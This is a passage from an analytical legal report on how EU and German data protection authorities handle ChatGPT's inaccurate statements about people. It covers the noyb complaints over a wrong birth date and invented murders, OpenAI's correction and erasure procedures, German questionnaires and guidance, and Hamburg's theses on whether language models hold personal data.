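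The approach is hard to apply to ChatGPT because people use the same text box to ask for a poem and to ask whether a job applicant has a criminal record. Only the second request needs a factually accurate answer, so OpenAI would have to recognise it and either check the answer against reliable sources or refuse. Web search can help with this, but it may return an article about someone else with the same name.

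An authority would learn very little from an average score across all questions, because a model can score well while inventing most of what it writes about people with rare names and few mentions online. More useful evidence would be OpenAI's test results on questions about private individuals, the share of those questions that ChatGPT declines to answer, and a record of what the company changed after complaints.

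### Access, rectification and erasure

Under Article 15, people can ask a controller for a copy of their data and any available information about its source. They also have a right to have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16, and to have data erased in certain cases under Article 17. The controller must normally respond within a month. The taskforce called it imperative that people can exercise these rights easily and wanted OpenAI to keep improving its procedures.

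The taskforce report also noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when it cannot correct the data because of ChatGPT's technical complexity, but did not rule on whether this is enough. If ChatGPT falsely states that a practising doctor has lost her medical licence, correction should make it answer that she has one. Erasure should only stop it mentioning the licence, which may be of less use to her. Article 16 gives her the right to a correction, and nothing in it lets the controller substitute erasure because that is easier.

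Erasure can mean several things. Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* describes a common practice in which companies delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain models that have already learned from the data. This does not help against an invented statement, which has no false source to delete, so the company has to stop the output instead.

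OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, describes how anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. They have to state what is wrong and why, and provide links to the chats and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as their role in public life and the sensitivity and age of the information. The page describes no way to have a false statement replaced with a true one.

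OpenAI also writes there that it assesses accuracy from the information in the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". The EU Court of Justice accepted a similar limit for search engines in *TU and RE v Google* (2022). It required people who want a link removed to show that the linked information is manifestly inaccurate, and did not make Google investigate the facts. But ChatGPT writes the statement itself instead of linking to what someone else has published, and it is harder to justify making the data subject disprove a claim that nobody had made before.

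OpenAI received 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 534, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It also carried out 739,248 of 751,976 deletion requests at least in part. Many of these requests probably concerned users' own accounts, which are much easier to search and delete than information a model has learned. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats people about whom ChatGPT has made false statements.

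### The wrong birth date

The first noyb complaint, filed with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, is a simple example of how these rights work. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for him instead of saying it did not know.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused the complainant's request to correct or erase the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him. Its response to his access request did not disclose what data it processed about him, where they came from or who received them. The complaint asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to grant access and comply with the GDPR,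 and impose a fine.

By the taskforce's reasoning, OpenAI's answer about the date is weak, because technical difficulty does not excuse a failure to correct it and a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not make the date accurate. Blocking everything about a public figure also goes much further than the request and deprives other people of lawful information. However, to make ChatGPT give the right date, OpenAI would have to obtain and store it, and someone who values privacy may not want that. The most proportionate answer would have been for ChatGPT to refuse only to give his date of birth, but OpenAI told him that it could not do this.

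In response to his access request, the company may be unable to trace a made-up date to any page, because the date may not have come from one. But it can search its training datasets for his name. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that companies can clearly keep records of their training data and so have at least some idea of the sources.

The procedure has been slow. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists a conciliation attempt by the Austrian authority on 23 May 2024, the day the taskforce presented its report. In June OpenAI answered the access request, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, its list of cases, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026.

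### The invented murders

The second complaint concerns a far more serious falsehood about a private person. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposedly murdered boys was about the same as between his real sons.

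These true details make it harder to dismiss the answer as fiction or as a story about a namesake. Checking the input is also not enough, since correct facts about Holmen ended up in a false story. When he complained to OpenAI, it sent him a standard reply. noyb filed the complaint with Norway's authority on 20 March 2025, since Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the processing of his data, and suggested a fine.

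ChatGPT had by then stopped repeating the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. Web search makes a repetition less likely, but the story's absence does not prove that OpenAI has corrected the underlying model. To check that, an authority would have to test the model with web search switched off and with different versions of the question. According to the complaint, the original conversation also remained available through its link.

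Defamation law might also help Holmen. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) considers it an imperfect remedy, because libel rules differ between countries and focus more on damages than on preventing further false statements. The paper finds rectification and erasure more promising but questions whether they are technically feasible. Holmen's complaint tests that feasibility by asking for a change to the model as well as a fine.

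Noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Irish office mainly did sales work and had no real power over the model, but the Irish authority became the lead authority. Noyb received an update from it on 30 June 2025. The case was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed the complaint. The Irish authority is therefore considering both a trivial error and a grave one, and could use them to decide how much accuracy the GDPR requires.

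## How German authorities questioned OpenAI and used the report

The German state authorities began by asking questions, whereas the Garante had stopped ChatGPT before investigating it. Lutz Hasse, then Thuringia's data protection commissioner (TLfDI), explained why in TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 14 April. The authorities needed to know more about OpenAI's data sources, its algorithms and whether it passed data to third parties with commercial interests. He wrote that hasty assessments would not do justice to the issues, and that the authorities would first gather the information and evaluate it together through the DSK.

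According to a Bundestag paper of June 2023, members of parliament had asked the federal government whether it could block ChatGPT as Italy had done. The government replied that any measures against OpenAI were for the competent independent authorities to decide.

### The questions of April 2023

Around 20 April 2023, several state authorities, including those of Schleswig-Holstein, Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, sent OpenAI a questionnaire that they had coordinated through the DSK AI group. Schleswig-Holstein's authority published it on 19 April after a freedom of information request, according to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*. The authorities asked how OpenAI collected, stored and trained on personal data from publicly accessible sources, and what it did with ChatGPT users' data.

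Oliver Stirböck, a Free Democrat in Hesse's state parliament, later listed the subject areas of the Hessian commissioner's questions. According to Stirböck (2024), in *ChatGPT und Datenschutz*, they were:

- the principles of data processing;
- the lawfulness of the processing;
- data subjects' rights and transparency;
- data security, and data protection by design and by default;
- the data protection impact assessment;
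- the protection of children and young people;
- transfers of data outside the EU;
- use by other services or companies.

Some of these questions are hard to answer with general assurances. For example, Article 35 GDPR requires a written analysis of risks, called an impact assessment, before high-risk processing begins. An authority that asks for the assessment and its date can see whether OpenAI had considered the risks before it launched ChatGPT. The last item on the list extends beyond ChatGPT, since Microsoft, SAP and others were building OpenAI's technology into their own products.

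### OpenAI's answers and the second round

OpenAI had until 11 June to reply, according to an AFP report in The Journal (2023). It answered at the end of June. Dieter Kugelmann, Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner, who led the DSK AI group, called the answer cooperative and extensive in his activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2023* (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024). He did not reproduce the answer or mention whether the authorities had extended the deadline.

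The authorities' follow-up questions are the best clue to its contents. Kugelmann wrote that they still needed more specific information, and in October 2023 they sent a second set of questions, again coordinated through the DSK AI group. Rhineland-Palatinate's version had 79 questions, according to the IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023). They concerned the lawfulness of the processing, especially of special categories of data, and the rights of access, rectification and erasure. According to the law firm Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), the authorities also wanted to know whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data.

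OpenAI's first answer had evidently not settled these points. The question about recognising personal data is particularly important because the taskforce later called for filters that depend on recognising it.

In June 2024, Stirböck asked the Hessian government how it assessed OpenAI's answers and what sanctions it planned. The interior minister, Roman Poseck, replied that only the state's data protection commissioner could examine OpenAI, and that the commissioner took no instructions from the government. This was legally correct, but it did not tell parliament what OpenAI had written.

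### The German questions and the common questionnaire

Several authorities sent OpenAI the common questionnaire annexed to the taskforce report. According to The Decoder, the questionnaire's topics include legal bases, transparency, data security, retention periods and data subjects' rights. The German authorities had asked about all five in April 2023, about a week after the EDPB created the taskforce, so they are unlikely to have taken their list from it. The taskforce need not have copied the German list either, because anyone who works through the GDPR will arrive at similar topics.

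The taskforce's questionnaire, which runs to five pages according to Philip Lee, is a template that any authority can send to OpenAI. Using a common template made it easier to compare what OpenAI told different authorities. William Fry also recommended the questionnaire to other companies as a checklist for their own compliance. The German questions of October 2023 followed up on answers OpenAI had already given, so they were better suited than the questionnaire to testing its explanations.

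### German guidance before the taskforce report

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), the DSK's guidance for organisations that use AI applications, is dated 6 May 2024, seventeen days before the taskforce report, so it could not rely on the published report. The DSK had a draft by its meeting of 24 January. According to the minutes, the BfDI wanted the DSK's AI group to treat some questions in more detail, and Berlin asked for more on technical and organisational measures. The DSK requested changes by March and commissioned a separate paper for manufacturers.

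BfDI staff were also working on the taskforce report at the time, so ideas may have passed between the two groups, but the minutes record no such exchange.

The guidance is for companies and public bodies that want to use a chatbot, whereas the taskforce examined the company that makes one. An organisation should decide what it will use the application for before starting, because otherwise nobody can check whether that use requires personal data. If it uses an outside provider's cloud service for its own purposes, the provider is often a processor, which handles data on behalf of the organisation as controller, and the two need a contract. If both influence why and how the data are processed, they may instead be joint controllers.

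The DSK's position on accuracy was close to the one the taskforce later took. The DSK warned that incorrect output about people can make processing unlawful. It was more specific than the taskforce about correction, requiring that an AI application allow false personal data to be corrected, for example directly or by training the model further.

### From citing the report to acting on it

The clearest German use of the taskforce report comes from Thuringia. TLfDI's *7. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz nach der DS-GVO* (2025), which covers 2024, has a section on the taskforce report. The office, by then under Tino Melzer, also states that it took part in the taskforce as one of the German authorities' representatives, so the BfDI was not the only German authority there. One passage wrongly says the taskforce was founded in May 2024, which is when it presented its report, but the office says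 twice that it took part. It does not describe what it contributed.

Thuringia summarised the report, which covers OpenAI's duties, and applied the same points to organisations in the state that use ChatGPT. A town hall that lets its clerks draft letters with ChatGPT, for example, would need a legal basis for processing the personal data in the prompts and output, and for any further use of that data by OpenAI for training or analysis. It would also have to tell users which data it processes and why.

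Of the taskforce's arguments, the TLfDI changed the one about fairness most. The taskforce had said that OpenAI may not shift its risks onto users. According to the TLfDI, an organisation that introduces ChatGPT may not leave individual users to assess the risks. It must examine those risks and OpenAI's countermeasures before it allows and regulates the use. Telling staff to "be careful with personal data" would hardly meet this requirement.

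On accuracy, the TLfDI wrote that ChatGPT could only suppress output reported as false, not correct it. It said organisations should at least tell users about this defect, which in case of doubt could make using the system unlawful. The taskforce had found that warnings alone were not enough, but had not said what this meant for an organisation that uses the chatbot.

Thuringia's advice on data subjects' rights is less satisfying. The TLfDI accepts that organisations cannot fulfil requests concerning ChatGPT directly and must use the channels OpenAI provides. If a resident complains about a false statement in a letter, the town hall can correct the letter but depends on OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from repeating the statement. The TLfDI does not explain what the town hall should do if OpenAI refuses.

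Thuringia's data protection authority adopted much of the taskforce's reasoning, but its statistics show no sign of enforcement based on that reasoning. In 2024 it took 43 corrective measures under Article 58(2) GDPR, but did not restrict or ban any processing. It issued 38 fines totalling €50,840, mostly for unauthorised video surveillance.

Baden-Württemberg's commissioner, Tobias Keber, cited the report much sooner, in a talk on AI in public administration on 18 July 2024. In his slides, *KI, Datenschutz und öffentliche Verwaltung* (Keber, 2024), he quoted the finding that transparency measures do not satisfy the accuracy principle and pointed to the related questions in the annex. He presented the report alongside the DSK guidance and an Austrian text that requires people to be told in any case that AI output can be misleading and false. The slides contain no ruling on whether an authority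 may use ChatGPT.

Other German documents relied on different texts. Rhineland-Palatinate's activity report for 2023 appeared in August 2024, after the taskforce report, but its chapter on AI covers the German questionnaires and the DSK guidance and does not mention the European taskforce. The omission means little, since the activity report covers the previous year. The Hessian government told Stirböck that its model rules for generative AI in the state administration would take account of the DSK guidance. It did not mention the taskforce report, which is understandable because the DSK guidance was written for users of AI, such as the government's own staff.

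### Does a language model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took up a question that matters for nearly every other duty. On 15 July 2024 he published HmbBfDI's *Diskussionspapier* (2024), which he described as a stimulus for debate. It has three theses, all based on the view that large language models store no personal data:

1. Merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR. A system that uses the model may still process personal data, especially in its output, and must then comply.
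2. Data subjects cannot direct their rights of access, erasure or rectification at the model itself. They can direct them at least at the system's input and output.
3. Training with personal data must comply with the GDPR, but unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the model in an AI system.

The technical case for the first thesis is serious. A trained model is a very long list of numbers. During training, a program splits text into short fragments and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Each number reflects a vast amount of text, and nobody can open the file and look up a person as they could in a customer database. A name appears only when the system responds to a prompt.

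Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case supports this view. ChatGPT attributed murders to him that had never happened. It could produce the story from general patterns in crime reports, without a record of the murders in the model. An authority that concentrates on the output deals with the actual harm and does not have to search billions of numbers for a statement that may not be there.

Hamburg's position also has a practical argument in its favor. If every model contained personal data, a small firm that downloaded one to its own computer could become responsible for data about millions of people it had never heard of, with no sensible way to answer their access requests.

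The opposing argument is that a file can contain personal data even if people can't read it. Under recital 26 GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, considering cost, time and available technology. Baden-Württemberg's authority applied this to AI in a paper on legal bases, which Keber quoted in the same talk. In its view, the answer depends on when one makes the assessment. An authority must examine the training method and how likely it is that someone could identify people by manipulating the system in unusual ways. A model might therefore count as anonymous today but not next year, if a cheaper method of extracting data appears.

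Keber gave his talk three days after Hamburg published its theses, and presented them alongside his own authority's test, which is difficult to reconcile with them. If a model repeats a private telephone number that was in its training data but not in the prompt, the model must have contained the number in some form. Holmen's case also supports the view that models can contain personal data. ChatGPT needed no stored record to invent the crime, but it also correctly named his home town, probably from something it had learned.

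Thuringia's report leans toward a similar view. The TLfDI wrote that the text generator obviously contains knowledge that it outputs when prompted, and wondered whether this might include personal data that is not widely known. It also asked whether the system could have learned to classify people, for example by sexual orientation. It considered it unclear how a citizen could even check whether the model stores knowledge about them.

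Hamburg's argument works well for someone whose name appeared once among billions of sentences and whom nobody can get the model to describe, but it fails for passages that a model has memorised and can repeat. The first thesis is weak because it applies one rule to both cases, and the EDPB rejected such a general rule in Opinion 28/2024.

The German authorities discussed the question in Speyer at the end of August 2024, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2024* (2025). In November the DSK set up a permanent working group on AI, led by Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg. Its first tasks included data subjects' rights and how unlawful training affects the later use of a model. Hamburg had answered both questions in July, but the DSK evidently did not consider them settled.

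### What this means for an erasure request

Suppose Petra Lindner, the cyclist in the invented example above, asks OpenAI to erase the sentence about her multiple sclerosis. Under Hamburg's theses, she could demand that ChatGPT stop revealing her illness. Because her rights also apply to training, she could ask OpenAI to remove the sentence from its training data, but she could not demand a change to the trained model.

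On the opposing view, she could do so if someone could reasonably extract the sentence from the model. OpenAI would then have the heavier burden of altering the model or showing that extraction was not realistically possible. DSK guidance had already named further training as one way to correct false data. Hamburg could reply that further training is only a method of improving the output and does not show what the model stores.

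If Lindner is concerned only with ChatGPT, a reliable output filter may give her most of what she wants under either view. The dispute matters more when a developer supplies its model to other companies, because a filter built into one chatbot does not protect her in another that runs on the same model. Under Hamburg's approach, she would have to find and ask each operator, while under the opposing view she could ask the developer to address the problem in the model itself.

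Hamburg's third thesis would also let an operator use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully, provided the operator's own use was lawful. The EDPB later required operators to carry out an appropriate check in such cases if the model still contains personal data.

### The BfDI's later guidance

The guide for federal authorities that followed the BfDI's consultation on AI deals with users of AI, as Thuringia's advice does. A ministry using ChatGPT is in much the same position as the Thuringian town hall, because it controls what its staff enter but not how OpenAI trained the model. The guide can shape what federal bodies buy and how they use it.

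### Where the German proceedings stand

Neither Thuringia's report for 2024 nor the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry on Rhineland-Palatinate records a German fine or order against OpenAI. The entry, *Rheinland-Palatinate data protection authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's personal data processing practices*, gives the status as "under deliberation". Its latest event is the request for more information that the authority announced on 26 October 2023. An entry this old is weak evidence that the case is still active, because the authority could have closed or transferred its file without the tracker being updated.

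Loschelder argued in November 2023 that the German examination would continue even if OpenAI moved to Ireland, because it also concerned past processing. The taskforce later took a similar view of investigations into the period before February 2024. The Rome court's judgment of March 2026 weakens that argument considerably. If German courts followed the judgment, a state authority that had not made a final decision by 15 February 2024 would have had to hand its case to the Irish authority.

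It is unclear whether the German authorities, like some others, sent their files to Ireland. If they did, the Irish authority would have OpenAI's answers from June 2023 and any reply to the 79 questions. The German authorities could still take part as authorities concerned and object to an Irish draft decision. By autumn 2026, neither of the noyb complaints in Ireland had led to a decision.
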